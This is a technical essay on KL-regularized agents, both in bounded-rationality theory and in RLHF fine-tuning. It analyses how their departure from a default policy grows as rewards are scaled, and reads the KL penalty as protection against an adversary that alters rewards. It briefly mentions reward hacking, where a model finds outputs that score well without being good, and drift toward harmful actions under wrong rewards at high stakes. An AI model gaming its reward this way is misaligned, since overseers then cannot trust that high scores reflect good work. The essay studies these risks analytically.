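# How the caution of KL-regularized agents changes as stakes are scaled up

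## KL-regularized choice, and what caution and stakes mean

A KL-regularized agent maximizes expected reward minus a penalty for departing from a default way of behaving. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. Theorists of bounded rationality, who study decision-making with limited time and attention, use such agents to model people and animals. AI developers use the same objective in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where they fine-tune a language model on a reward derived from human judgements and penalize it for drifting from the model they started with. In both cases, the agent behaves roughly as it would by default, but favours actions with higher reward. This looks like caution, and whether it persists when a decision matters more depends on what one means by "caution"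 and "matters more".

### The agent and its objective

Suppose an agent can wait, act routinely or act drastically. Waiting earns a reward of 0, routine action earns 1 and drastic action earns 3. Out of habit, the agent waits with probability 0.90, acts routinely with probability 0.099 and acts drastically with probability 0.001. These probabilities are its default policy, π0, which is how it would act if it did not depart from habit, imitation or prior training. The default policy is also called the "prior policy" or "reference policy".

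The KL divergence of a policy π from the default is

D(π‖π0) = Σ π(a) log( π(a) / π0(a) ),

where the sum runs over the actions a. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise, and it is lopsided. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the penalty is large where the new policy puts substantial probability on something the reference made unlikely. A policy of always waiting lies only 0.11 nats from the default in the example, because the default nearly always waits. A policy of always acting drastically lies log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, away. Dropping an option is cheap, then, and taking up an unusual one is expensive. For an action with default probability zero the cost is infinite: Gottwald and Braun (2018), in *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic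 constraints*, note that the divergence is well defined only if the new policy gives that action zero probability too. No finite reward can bring it in.

Write λ for the information price, the reward the agent gives up per nat of departure. The agent then chooses π to maximize

Σ π(a) r(a) − λ D(π‖π0).

At λ = 1, sticking to the default scores 0.102, all of it from the occasional routine or drastic act. Always acting drastically scores 3 − 6.9 = −3.9. The best policy lies between them:

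π(a) = π0(a) exp(r(a)/λ) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The textbook's proof is short. Call this policy π*. With a little algebra one can rewrite the score of any policy π as λ log Z − λ D(π‖π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second reaches its maximum of zero exactly when π equals π*.

| Action | Default probability | Reward | Chosen probability at λ = 1 |
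|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.900 | 0 | 0.757 |
| Act routinely | 0.099 | 1 | 0.226 |
| Act drastically | 0.001 | 3 | 0.017 |

The agent still waits three times in four. It takes the drastic action less than one time in fifty, though about 17 times as often as its default would. This policy has an average utility of 0.28 and diverges from the default by 0.10 nats, so it scores 0.17 after the divergence penalty. As λ approaches zero, the agent becomes an ordinary maximizer and always takes the drastic action. As λ grows without limit, the agent returns to its default. Gottwald and Braun derive the same family of policies by maximizing expected utility while keeping the agent's average divergence below a fixed bound. The penalty weight λ then appears as the multiplier attached to that bound.

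In RLHF, β usually denotes the KL penalty coefficient, so a large β keeps the policy near its default. In the bounded-rationality literature, β usually denotes the "inverse temperature" and the coefficient is 1/β, so a large β lets the policy move further from its default. At β = 10, the penalty per nat of KL divergence is ten units of reward under the first convention and a tenth of a unit under the second. Writing the coefficient as λ avoids this ambiguity.

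### Where the objective comes from

One way to derive the KL penalty is to start from the idea that changing one's mind has a cost. In *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, Ortega and Braun (2012) assume that the cost of narrowing down possibilities depends only on how probable the target was beforehand, is higher for less probable targets, and adds up over successive steps. Only a logarithm satisfies these assumptions, and averaging this cost over the agent's choices gives the KL penalty.

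*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) interprets the KL penalty as the effort of a search in which the agent draws actions at random from its default. An action of probability p takes 1/p draws to find on average, and the penalty is proportional to the logarithm of that number. Drastic action takes 1,000 draws on average, and log 1,000 is the 6.9 nats from before. The agent can also carry out its policy by searching. It draws an action, accepts it with probability exp((r(a) − 3)/λ), where 3 is the best reward available, and draws again if it rejects. At λ = 1 it accepts every drastic action it draws, 14% of routine ones and 5% of draws to wait. It accepts an action after about 17 draws on average, and its choices have exactly the probabilities in the table. It never ranks its options or computes a divergence, which matters if the theory is to describe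 creatures too limited to optimize.

Economists derived a similar formula from rational inattention, a framework introduced by Christopher Sims. Matějka and McKay's *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* applies it to a person who does not know the payoffs of several actions and can study them before choosing. Studying subtracts λ from the person's payoff for each unit of uncertainty it removes. The person's choices follow a logit rule, which is the exponential form above with weights for prior beliefs. As λ rises, the choice depends less on the actual payoffs and more on the prior beliefs.

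The rationally inattentive person, however, in effect also chooses the default. Gottwald and Braun show that the best default for an agent across the situations it expects is its own average behaviour. *Abstraction in decision-makers with limited information processing capabilities* (Genewein and Braun, 2013) gives a small example in which an agent faces two equally likely tasks. Each task has a specialist action worth 1 in that task and nothing in the other, and a compromise action is worth 0.7 in both. When the penalty per unit of information is small, the agent picks the right specialist every time. When the penalty is 1, it always takes the compromise, and its default has moved there as well. A default that moves like this can't serve as a fixed point for measuring caution, unlike the default in the three-action example, which stays where it is.

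The reference model is also fixed in standard RLHF fine-tuning. Developers fit a reward model to human comparisons of responses, then train the language model to score well on it while penalizing divergence from the reference model. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the reference is most often the instruction-tuned model, though it can be an earlier checkpoint. *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* (2025) gives two purposes for the penalty: to preserve linguistic competence, and to prevent reward hacking, in which a model finds outputs that score well without being good. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the penalty as a price the policy pays for making unlikely responses more likely as it improves its reward.

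*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) finds that the KL-regularized objective used with human feedback takes the same form in training with verifiable rewards, where a correctness check replaces the human preference score. The paper adds that the algorithms used in practice optimize surrogates that only approximate this objective. The exponential formula therefore gives the policy that training is meant to produce, and whether a trained model reaches it is an empirical question.

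### Two senses of caution

The agent in the example waits most of the time and almost never does anything drastic. It is cautious in the sense that the penalty keeps its policy's KL divergence from its default small. But "cautious" can also mean pessimistic, that is, giving extra weight to bad possibilities when valuing an option.

An agent can stay close to its default without avoiding gambles, and vice versa. Suppose the value of 3 for drastic action is the average of two equally likely results, 8 and −2. The KL-regularized agent behaves as before, because its objective depends only on the average. Now take an extreme pessimist that values every option by its worst result and has no penalty for leaving the default. It values drastic action at −2, waiting at 0 and routine action at 1, so it always chooses routine action. It avoids the gamble but moves 2.3 nats from a default that mostly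 waits, over twenty times as far as the KL-regularized agent moved.

The two are easy to confuse because the same mathematics can describe both. Ortega and Braun apply the exponential formula to beliefs as well as to actions. A positive inverse temperature shifts probability towards actions with higher payoffs. A negative one, applied to beliefs about the world, shifts probability towards worse outcomes, and as it approaches negative infinity the agent expects only the worst. At an inverse temperature of −0.1, the believed chance of the −2 outcome would rise from 0.50 to 0.73. KL divergence keeps the agent's behaviour near a habit when the formula is applied to actions, and limits how far its pessimistic beliefs can depart from a probability model when it is applied to beliefs.

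The classic reason to think that people are pessimistic in roughly this way is Daniel Ellsberg's problem of two urns, which Ortega and colleagues describe as boxes. Each box holds 100 balls, black or white. Suppose the first holds fifty of each, and you aren't told the mix in the second. You win $100 if a ball drawn from the box you choose is black. Most people choose the first box. If the prize is then switched to white before a ball is drawn, most people stay with the first box. No single probability of drawing black from the second box explains both choices, because preferring the first box for black implies that this probability is below one half, and preferring it for white implies that it is above one half. Leonard Savage made these choices himself, even though they violate the theory of subjective expected utility that he formulated.

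This kind of uncertainty, where the agent does not trust any single probability distribution, is called ambiguity, and disliking it is called ambiguity aversion. One explanation from Ortega and colleagues is that people value the second box less because they distrust their own model of it. They add that someone who knew and trusted the person setting up the experiment might value it more. Formal models of ambiguity aversion let an imagined opponent distort the probabilities, subject to a penalty, or use the worst case over a set of distributions.

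Staying close to the default is only as safe as the default itself. If the default gave drastic action a probability of 0.90 and waiting 0.001, an agent that stayed close to it would usually act drastically. Even with the original default, which gives drastic action a probability of 0.001, an agent that follows it exactly through 1,000 independent decisions has a 63% chance of acting drastically at least once. The penalty also helps preserve a language model's bad habits from before fine-tuning, along with its good ones.

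### What it means to raise the stakes

Raising the stakes means multiplying every utility by the same positive number s, the stakes factor, and changing nothing else. At s = 10, the rewards in the example become 0, 10 and 30. If drastic action was a gamble between 8 and −2, it becomes a gamble between 80 and −20. The ranking of the options and the odds stay the same, but every difference between options is ten times as large. Several similar changes have different effects.

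Adding a constant to every reward doesn't raise the stakes. If every action earns an extra 100, rewards of 0, 1 and 3 become 100, 101 and 103, but the differences between them stay the same. The agent's choice probabilities don't change either, because the extra 100 multiplies each term in the exponential formula by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to one.

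An experimenter who multiplies payments does not necessarily raise s by the same factor, or at all, because utility need not be proportional to money. If someone's utility is the logarithm of wealth, doubling the wealth that each option leads to adds log 2 to every utility and leaves the gaps between them unchanged. If utility is the square root of the money won, multiplying the prizes by 100 gives s = 10. For someone who already has nearly all they want, the gaps can even shrink. Suppose the utility of x dollars is 1 − exp(−x/100), and routine and drastic action pay $100 and $300. The gap in utility between them is 0.32. Multiplying both payments by ten reduces the gap to less than 0.0001, so the choice between those two actions matters far less to this person, even though much more money is involved.

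Changing the units of reward doesn't change the agent's behaviour if λ is converted too. If rewards of 0, 1 and 3 dollars, with λ at one dollar per nat, are restated in cents, the rewards become 0, 100 and 300 and λ becomes 100 cents per nat. *Free Energy and the Generalized Optimality Equations for Sequential Decision Making* (Ortega and Braun, 2012) describes the inverse temperature as the conversion factor between units of information and units of utility, and a conversion factor must change with the units. When the stakes really rise, the rewards grow but λ stays the same.

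Multiplying all utilities by s does not change what an expected-utility maximizer chooses. If drastic action has the highest expected utility, it still does after every utility is multiplied by ten. The scale of utility is arbitrary in standard theory, since any positive multiple of a utility function represents the same preferences. Scale matters to the KL-regularized agent because it incurs a fixed penalty of λ per nat of divergence from its default. Its choice therefore depends on the ratio s/λ, its effective precision, and a higher ratio moves it further from the default.

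Whether that is a fault depends on why the penalty is there. If λ represents the effort of thinking, it is sensible for an agent to depart further from its habits when more is at stake, because a larger reward justifies more thought. A developer who added the penalty out of distrust for the reward model has more reason to worry, because multiplying the reward by ten also multiplies its errors by ten.

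## Why multiplying rewards moves the agent away from its default

Multiply every reward by the stakes factor s, and the agent chooses its policy π to maximize

s · E[r] − λ D(π‖π0),

where E[r] is the policy's average reward at the original scale. This is the same as

s · ( E[r] − (λ/s) D(π‖π0) ).

The s in front stretches every policy's score by the same positive factor, so it has no effect on which policy comes out best. What remains in the bracket is the original problem with an information price of λ/s. An agent facing fourfold rewards therefore behaves exactly as it would if the rewards had stayed put and leaving the default had become four times cheaper. Only the effective precision k = s/λ matters to the choice, and the best policy is

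π_k(a) = π0(a) exp(k r(a)) / Z_k,

where Z_k again makes the probabilities add up to one.

Two problems with the same k can differ in value to the agent. Rewards of 0, 4 and 12 with λ = 4 lead to the same choices as rewards of 0, 1 and 3 with λ = 1, but the agent's best score after the penalty is 0.69 in the first problem and 0.17 in the second. Ortega and colleagues, who use this identity to convert decision problems into one another, require the scores to match as well. Subtracting 0.52 from every reward in the first problem makes the scores match without changing behaviour, because a constant added to every reward cancels out.

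### Why the agent can only move away

Take the agent's best policy at some precision k, and call its average reward R and its divergence D. At a higher precision k′, call the best policy's average reward R′ and its divergence D′. Each policy is the best at its own precision, so

kR − D ≥ kR′ − D′ and k′R′ − D′ ≥ k′R − D.

Adding the two inequalities gives (k′ − k)(R′ − R) ≥ 0, so R′ ≥ R. The inequality for k then gives D′ − D ≥ k(R′ − R) ≥ 0, so raising the stakes cannot lower the divergence.

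This argument does not use the formula for KL divergence. An agent with a different penalty for departing from its default, weighted by a fixed λ, also moves away from that default as the stakes rise, at least when distance is measured by its own penalty. The exponential form of the policy is less general. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo et al., 2020) shows that other information costs can lead a rationally inattentive person to follow choice rules other than the logit.

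For the KL agent, calculus also gives the speed of the movement. The derivation takes a few lines in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026). As k increases, log Z_k grows at a rate equal to the average reward E[r], and E[r] grows at a rate equal to Var(r), the variance of reward under the agent's current policy. Putting the best policy into the definition of the divergence gives

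D = k E[r] − log Z_k.

The term k E[r] grows at the rate E[r] + k Var(r), and log Z_k grows at the rate E[r]. Subtracting leaves

dD/dk = k Var(r).

A variance cannot be negative, so the divergence cannot fall as rewards are scaled up. It stays constant only if every action the agent might take has the same reward, and then the agent has no reason to leave its default at any stakes. *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (Dong, Lee et al., 2026) proves the same result for control policies fine-tuned with a learned estimate of each action's value.

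At very low stakes, the agent moves only slightly from its default. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) approximates the divergence as D ≈ ½ k² Var0(r), where Var0(r) is the variance of reward under the default. Doubling the stakes then quadruples the divergence, but it remains small. In the three-action example, the variance is 0.098, so at k = 0.1 the divergence is only about 0.0005 nats.

Gottwald and Braun (2019), in *Bounded Rational Decision-Making from Elementary Computations That Reduce Uncertainty*, show that as the precision of a KL-regularized agent rises, its policy moves away from the default on a wide class of distance measures, not just KL divergence. The class contains every measure that increases whenever a policy shifts a little probability from one action to another that it already favours more strongly, compared with the default. They also show that the policies at lower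 precision can be read as earlier steps of a single process of deliberation, so higher stakes take the agent further through the same process.

### The three-action example at higher stakes

In the example from the previous section, λ is 1, so k and s are equal. The agent's default behavior and the relative merits of the three actions are the same in every row below.

| Stakes factor s | Wait | Act routinely | Act drastically | Divergence from default (nats) |
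|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 84.3% | 15.3% | 0.4% | 0.02 |
| 1 | 75.7% | 22.6% | 1.7% | 0.10 |
| 2 | 44.2% | 35.9% | 19.8% | 1.20 |
| 3 | 8.2% | 18.1% | 73.7% | 4.78 |
| 4 | 0.5% | 3.2% | 96.3% | 6.55 |

Most of the change in divergence happens within a narrow range of stakes. Going from s = 0.5 to s = 1 adds less than a tenth of a nat, while going from 2 to 3 adds 3.6. Someone who watched this agent only at stakes of 1 and below would see it wait at least three-quarters of the time, and would have little warning of how it behaves at 4. Above 4, the divergence levels off because it cannot exceed 6.9 nats, the divergence of a policy that always acts drastically.

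The odds between any two actions a and b explain the sudden change:

π_k(a) / π_k(b) = ( π0(a) / π0(b) ) · exp( k (r(a) − r(b)) ).

By default, the agent acts drastically once for every 900 times it waits. The reward for drastic action is 3 higher than the reward for waiting, so multiplying both rewards by s multiplies those odds by exp(3s), a factor of about 20 for each unit of s. The odds of drastic action against waiting are 1 to 45 at s = 1, 1 to 2.2 at s = 2, and 181 to 1 at s = 4. Drastic action becomes more likely than waiting when exp(3s) passes 900, at s = log(900)/3, or about 2.27. The agent's most likely action is waiting until s reaches about 2.21, routine action from there to about 2.30, and drastic action above that.

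The same formula shows that a low default probability gives little protection. If the default gave drastic action a probability of one in a million instead of one in a thousand, drastic action would overtake waiting at s = 4.57 instead of 2.27. Making the action a thousand times less likely under the default only roughly doubles the stakes at which it overtakes waiting.

The probability of routine action rises to a peak of 36% at about s = 2.04, and then routine action loses most of that probability to drastic action. As k increases, an action's probability changes at the rate π_k(a)(r(a) − E[r]), so it rises as long as the action's reward is above the agent's current average. Routine action earns 1, and the agent's average reward (at the original scale) reaches 1 at that peak. Someone running trials at moderate stakes could conclude that the agent responds to larger rewards by doing more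 routine work, which is true only up to the peak.

### When the rewards are wrong, and when they are right

Suppose the estimated reward for drastic action is wrong, and the action actually does harm in proportion to the stakes, with one unit of harm at s = 1 and four units at s = 4. The expected harm, which is the probability of drastic action times the size of the harm, is 0.017 units at s = 1, 0.40 at s = 2 and 3.85 at s = 4. A fourfold rise in stakes therefore raises expected harm about 228-fold. The larger harm accounts for a factor of 4, and the higher probability of drastic action accounts for a factor of 57.

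An ordinary maximizer with the same mistaken estimate would always act drastically, at any stakes. Its expected harm would be 1 unit at s = 1 and 4 units at s = 4, so the KL-regularized agent does less harm at both levels. But the agent's penalty prevents 98% of the maximizer's expected harm at s = 1 and only 4% at s = 4.

With more than three actions, an agent can drift into a whole group of outcomes that it should avoid. According to *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment*, the rate of this drift is the covariance between the reward and membership of the group. If bad outcomes tend to have high estimated rewards, the covariance is positive and higher stakes push the agent towards them. Lowering k slows the drift, but guaranteeing that it stops would require some information about which outcomes are bad.

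Dong and colleagues limit how far errors in estimated rewards can shift the agent's policy. They assume that every estimate is within ε of the true reward before rewards are multiplied by k. They show that the KL divergence between the agent's policy and the one it would follow if it knew the true rewards is then at most 2kε. The total variation distance, which is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one policy into the other, is at most ½(exp(2kε) − 1). With ε = 0.1, the limit on total variation distance is 11% at k = 1 and 61% at k = 4.

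They describe this as an exponential amplification of errors, but only the upper limit on the distance grows exponentially. The distance itself can never exceed 100%, so the limit rules nothing out once it passes that figure, which happens when kε is above 0.55. The result does show that errors too small to matter at low stakes can matter at high ones, though they do not always. For example, if every estimate is too high by the same amount, the agent's choices do not change at all.

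If the estimates are right, moving away from the default is an improvement. The best available reward at the original scale is 3. The agent's average shortfall from the best reward, multiplied by the stakes, is 2.7 at s = 1, 4.1 at s = 2 and 0.3 at s = 4. It rises at s = 2 because each mistake loses twice as much reward and the agent still makes many of them. By s = 4 it is much smaller, even though each mistake loses four times as much. Dong and colleagues conclude that no single fixed precision can both make good use of reliable estimates and protect against unreliable ones. A low precision limits the effect of errors in the estimates, but it also gives up most of the gains when there are no errors.

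### Forbidden actions, repeated choices and moving defaults

An action with a default probability of exactly zero stays at zero however high the stakes, but one with a default probability of one in a million can become likely. Prohibiting an action is therefore very different from strongly discouraging it. If the default ruled out drastic action in the example, higher stakes would lead the agent to routine action instead, and its divergence from the default could never exceed about 2.3 nats.

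Repeating a decision differs from raising its stakes because the penalties for departing from the default add up along with the rewards. Four decisions with rewards of 0, 1 and 3 offer the same possible total from drastic action as one decision with rewards of 0, 4 and 12, but each of the four carries its own penalty. Ortega and Braun, in their paper on sequential decisions, write the objective for a whole sequence as a sum of the rewards and penalties at each step. If the decisions do not affect one another, the agent treats each one as it would the original problem. It acts drastically 1.7% of the time in each, which gives a 6.6% chance that it does so at least once in four decisions.

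The result changes if the agent chooses once and then repeats its choice four times. Suppose its default for this single choice has the same probabilities as before. It collects four rewards but is penalized only once for departing from the default, so it faces the s = 4 problem and acts drastically with probability 96%. Summed rewards act like higher stakes only if the penalty is not summed too. A KL-regularized agent that picks a standing rule to follow many times will therefore move further from its default if it is penalized once than if it is penalized at every use.

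An agent may also choose its own default, as a rationally inattentive person in effect does. In the supplementary material for their paper, Matějka and McKay (2014) give the condition for the best default weights. Moving a little weight from one option in use to another must bring no gain on average across the payoffs that the person considers possible. This condition contains the information penalty λ, so the default can move along with the behaviour when the stakes rise, although the choices still depend only on s/λ.

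In Genewein and Braun's example of two specialist actions and a compromise, the default changes suddenly as s increases. With λ = 1, the default puts all its weight on the compromise until s reaches about 1.80. Above that, it splits its weight evenly between the two specialist actions. At s = 2, the agent picks the right specialist action 88% of the time.

The default probability of the specialist actions has risen from zero to one half, which could never happen with a fixed default. The argument from the two inequalities holds for any penalty, so higher stakes still cannot bring this agent's behaviour closer to its default at the time.

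### Does the information price stay fixed?

The discussion so far holds λ constant while s rises. Higher stakes move the agent away from its default only if λ grows more slowly than s. If λ rose in proportion to s, k would stay the same and so would the agent's behaviour. If λ rose faster, the agent would move closer to its default as the stakes rose.

*Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (Ortega and Braun, 2011) contains the fullest defence of a fixed exchange rate between reward and information. Ortega and Braun claim that a few axioms enforce a "unique conversion law" between the two. Their axioms closely resemble the assumptions behind the KL penalty and lead to the same logarithm of probability, multiplied by a constant. The constant can be any positive number, so the axioms determine the form of the law but not the rate. They also assume that only probability matters. Someone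 who suspects that a nat is worth more reward at high stakes will reject that assumption, and the theorem gives them no new reason to accept it.

Ortega and Braun also give a physical argument. Their paper on thermodynamics describes a piston pushing a gas molecule into one part of a box. If that part takes up a fraction p of the volume, the work required is proportional to −log p, at a rate that depends on the temperature. They apply the same reasoning to setting a coin, a door and a train, with a different conversion rate for each device. The argument follows Landauer's principle, which links units of information to units of energy. On this view, the rate depends on the device and not on what the agent stands to gain, so opening a door takes the same work whatever is behind it.

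This is a good reason to expect a fixed λ when energy is the main limit on deliberation and the agent uses the same machinery throughout. Many decisions have other limits. Ortega and colleagues acknowledge that many factors can limit deliberation, and they assume in their theory that a single parameter can represent them all.

The cost of time spent deciding may well grow with the stakes. Ortega and Braun give the example of a person with savings to invest, who loses returns while reading up on the options. If the savings are ten times as large, each week of reading costs about ten times as much in lost returns, so the cost of thinking grows by the same factor as the importance of the decision.

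In a simulation in Ortega and Braun's thermodynamics paper, a decision-maker draws random numbers between 1 and 10 and keeps the largest, with a penalty of 0.02 for each draw. The best plan is to stop after about 35 draws. If the value of the numbers is multiplied by four and the penalty stays the same, the best number of draws more than doubles, but if both are multiplied by four, it doesn't change. The number of draws plays the same role in this paper as the inverse temperature, 1/λ, so the agent has no reason to depart further from its default when the penalty for searching grows in proportion to the stakes.

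Most real cases probably fall between these extremes, with some drawbacks of thinking that grow with the stakes and others that do not. Suppose half of λ in the three-action example at s = 1 is effort, which stays the same, and half is the loss from delay, which grows in proportion to the stakes. Then λ = 0.5 + 0.5s. At s = 4, the effective precision is 1.6 instead of 4, and the agent acts drastically 8% of the time instead of 96%. However high the stakes go, the precision never exceeds 2 and the probability of drastic action never exceeds 20%. The agent still moves away from its default, but drastic action never becomes more likely than waiting.

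In an emergency, the harm from delay may grow even faster than the stakes. Ortega and Braun mention an antelope that has to choose an escape route from a predator and would be eaten before it had compared every route. Such an animal could be right to rely more on habit when its life is at stake.

Other ways of limiting deliberation also stop higher rewards from moving the agent away from its default. Gottwald and Braun compare an author who improves an article until a deadline with a student who does the least work needed to pass a class. The author has a fixed amount of effort, which corresponds to a fixed divergence budget. Multiplying the rewards changes neither the budget nor the best way to use it. The student can move back toward the default as rewards grow. Suppose the agent in the three-action example needs an average utility of only 0.28, which it earned at s = 1. At s = 4 its default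 alone earns 0.41, so it can stop deliberating and go back to waiting nine times in ten.

Ortega and Braun, two of the theory's proponents, accept that the inverse temperature may change with the set of options. They also suggest that it may change with context, which is one possible explanation of Allais's paradox, in which people reverse their preferences in ways that expected utility theory does not permit. Their paper on sequential decisions lets each decision in a sequence have its own inverse temperature. This flexibility makes the theory more realistic but less informative. If λ can take a different value at each level of stakes, the theory can fit an agent that moves further from its default as stakes rise, one that stays where it is, or one that moves back toward it. The theory predicts movement away from the default only if something other than the choices themselves determines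 λ. Experiments that raise people's rewards could test whether their λ stays roughly constant.

When an AI system is trained, developers choose the coefficient λ, so its value isn't determined by the effort of thinking. If they multiply the reward by four and leave λ unchanged, the scaling identity holds exactly for the training objective. The best policy for that objective is then the same as if they had kept the original reward and cut λ to a quarter.

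## The same agent read as guarding against wrong rewards

A developer who distrusts the reward model may add a KL penalty to protect against wrong rewards. The penalty does this in a precise sense, because the KL-regularized agent behaves exactly as if it were playing against an imagined opponent who sees its policy and then alters its rewards within limits. On this reward-adversary reading, the opponent's limits stay the same size as the rewards grow, so the agent does not become more careful when the stakes rise, even though a wrong reward then does more damage.

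### From a penalty to an opponent

An agent that always does the same thing is easy to exploit. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who always chooses rock loses to anyone who chooses paper (Eysenbach and Levine, 2019, *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*). Ortega and Lee (2014), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, showed that a KL-regularized agent mixes its actions as if it faced an opponent who could exploit it. The agent picks a policy π, and the opponent then subtracts an amount Δr(a) from the reward of each action (a negative Δr(a) raises the reward). The opponent tries to minimize the agent's reward, but incurs a penalty that grows exponentially with the size of a cut.

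The mathematical tool is convex duality, which describes a convex function by the straight lines that touch it from below. The KL penalty is a convex function of the policy, and each possible Δr supplies one line:

λ D(π‖π0) = max over Δr of [ Σ π(a) Δr(a) − λ ( Σ π0(a) exp(Δr(a)/λ) − 1 ) ].

The first sum is the average reward that the opponent removes, and the rest is the opponent's own penalty. An agent that maximizes reward minus λ D(π‖π0) is therefore maximizing what remains after the opponent's best move. (Ortega and Lee scale the opponent's penalty slightly differently, which adds the same constant to every cut and does not affect the agent's choices.)

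Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, replace the opponent's penalty with a hard limit. The opponent can make any changes that satisfy

Σ π0(a) exp(Δr(a)/λ) ≤ 1,

and pays nothing for them. To find its best move, write q(a) for π0(a) exp(Δr(a)/λ). The limit requires the q(a) to add up to at most one, and each cut is Δr(a) = λ log(q(a)/π0(a)). The average cut is then

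λ D(π‖π0) − λ Σ π(a) log( π(a) / q(a) ).

The second sum cannot be negative, and it is zero when q equals π. The opponent therefore does best with

Δr(a) = λ log( π(a) / π0(a) ).

The worst-case change to the reward lowers it for anything the agent does more often than its default policy would, and raises it for anything the agent does less often. On average, this change lowers the reward by exactly λ D(π‖π0), the KL penalty.

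In the three-action example at s = 1 and λ = 1, the opponent lowers the rewards for drastic action (3) and routine action (1) and raises the reward for waiting (0), so that all three equal 0.17. They are equal because, for the agent's best policy, r(a) − Δr(a) = λ log Z for every action. Ortega and Lee point out that this indifference between actions is typical of a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. The agent still has a reason to keep its exact mix of actions, because with any other mix the opponent could change the rewards again and leave it with less.

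If the opponent could have chosen the true rewards, the agent is guaranteed an average reward of at least its penalized score, which is 0.17 in the example.

With no changes, the sum in the limit is already 0.900 + 0.099 + 0.001 = 1, so the opponent can cut one reward only if it raises another. For example, it could remove the whole 3 from drastic action if it raised the reward for waiting by 0.02. The limit also rules out any changes that would lower the default policy's average reward. A developer who justifies the KL penalty this way assumes that the reward estimates are right on average for default behaviour, and doubts them only for departures from it.

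The opponent also changes only an action's average reward. If drastic action is a gamble between rewards of 8 and −2, this opponent doesn't change the odds of each outcome. The next section covers a different model, in which the opponent distorts those odds.

### Other routes to the same opponent

*Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, 2021) proves a version of this result that extends beyond KL divergence to any concave objective, including objectives for imitating an expert. The best policy under such an objective also maximizes ordinary expected reward for the worst-case reward function. In the three-action example this is true but uninformative, because the worst-case rewards are all 0.17, so every policy has the same expected reward.

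Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, study agents that earn a bonus for entropy, or spreading their choices over many actions. Apart from a constant, this bonus is a KL penalty whose default policy chooses every action with equal probability. They trained agents with and without the bonus on four simulated control tasks, then evaluated them on worst-case rewards. Both kinds of agent could earn high ordinary reward, but only those trained with the bonus did well on the worst-case rewards.

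The comparison confirms that training worked, but reveals little about how the agent would handle the reward errors that occur in practice. The worst-case reward was the ordinary reward minus the logarithm of the probability of the agent's action, and its average is exactly what the entropy bonus trains an agent to maximize. In a more independent test from the same paper, a simulated robot pushed a puck that the experimenters shifted partway through. All the agents did well without the disturbance, but only the one with the largest entropy coefficient coped with the larger shifts. This test disturbed the environment rather than the rewards, but it still supports the idea that a penalty must be large relative to the rewards to protect the agent.

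The constant that separates entropy from KL divergence affects the interpretation. Brekelmans and colleagues explain that without π0 in the limit on the opponent, the opponent can only raise rewards, not leave them unchanged. This led Eysenbach and Levine to argue in an appendix that a stronger entropy bonus might make the agent less robust to changes in reward. Putting π0 back removes both oddities.

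Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, work in the opposite direction, starting with a set of possible reward errors and deriving the penalty that protects against them. For errors within a ball of radius α around the estimates, the penalty is α times the length of the policy, treated as a vector of probabilities. With this penalty, the agent no longer has to search for the worst case at every step. On a grid of 25 squares, evaluating a policy took 0.02 seconds with the penalty and 54.8 seconds with an explicit search. α is measured in units of reward, so if rewards grow and α does not, this agent also follows its estimates more closely.

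### What the opponent does in two demonstrations

Brekelmans and colleagues illustrate the game with two actions worth 1.1 and 0.8, and plot every pair of rewards for which the agent's guarantee holds. This region is large when the penalty is strong. At λ = 10, with a default that chooses each action half the time, the agent picks the better action 50.7% of the time, and the opponent could cut that action's reward by up to 6.9. At λ = 0.1, the agent picks the better action 95% of the time, and the largest possible cut is 0.07. The region's boundary is almost straight when the penalty is strong and bends towards a right angle as the penalty weakens.

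Their second demonstration is a grid world in which an agent earns 5 for collecting a pill and loses 1 for stepping in water. They trained agents with penalties of different strengths and coloured each possible move by how the opponent would change its reward. In the square to the left of the goal, the opponent cuts the reward for moving right, the obvious move, and raises the reward for moving up or down towards the water. The size of each cut equals the move's advantage, which is how much better the move is than the agent's overall prospects in that square.

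The strongly penalized agent spreads its moves widely and withstands large reward cuts, but its penalized score is lower. The weakly penalized agent barely deviates from a single best route and withstands only small cuts. Brekelmans and colleagues varied λ and kept the rewards fixed, but by the scaling identity, their weakly penalized agent behaves as the strongly penalized one would at higher stakes.

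### The opponent's power stays fixed as rewards grow

Every term in the opponent's limit is positive, and together they add up to at most one, so no single term can exceed one. For each action this means

Δr(a) ≤ λ log( 1 / π0(a) ).

At λ = 1, the opponent can cut the reward by at most 0.11 for waiting, 2.31 for routine action and 6.91 for drastic action. These limits depend only on λ and the default policy, so multiplying the rewards by four does not change them.

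| Stakes factor s | Reward for drastic action | Opponent's cut | Share removed | Reward left for every action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.83 | 94% | 0.17 |
| 2 | 6 | 5.29 | 88% | 0.71 |
| 4 | 12 | 6.87 | 57% | 5.13 |
| 10 | 30 | 6.91 | 23% | 23.09 |

At s = 1, the opponent can make drastic action worthless by giving up very little elsewhere. Above s = 2.30, it cannot do so at all, because the reward for drastic action is more than 6.91. Drastic action also becomes the agent's most likely choice at about s = 2.30.

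With λ fixed, the reward-adversary reading is the original objective in another form, so it predicts the same behaviour. An agent that guards against wrong rewards in this way still moves away from its default as the stakes rise, as if large rewards were no more likely to be badly wrong than small ones.

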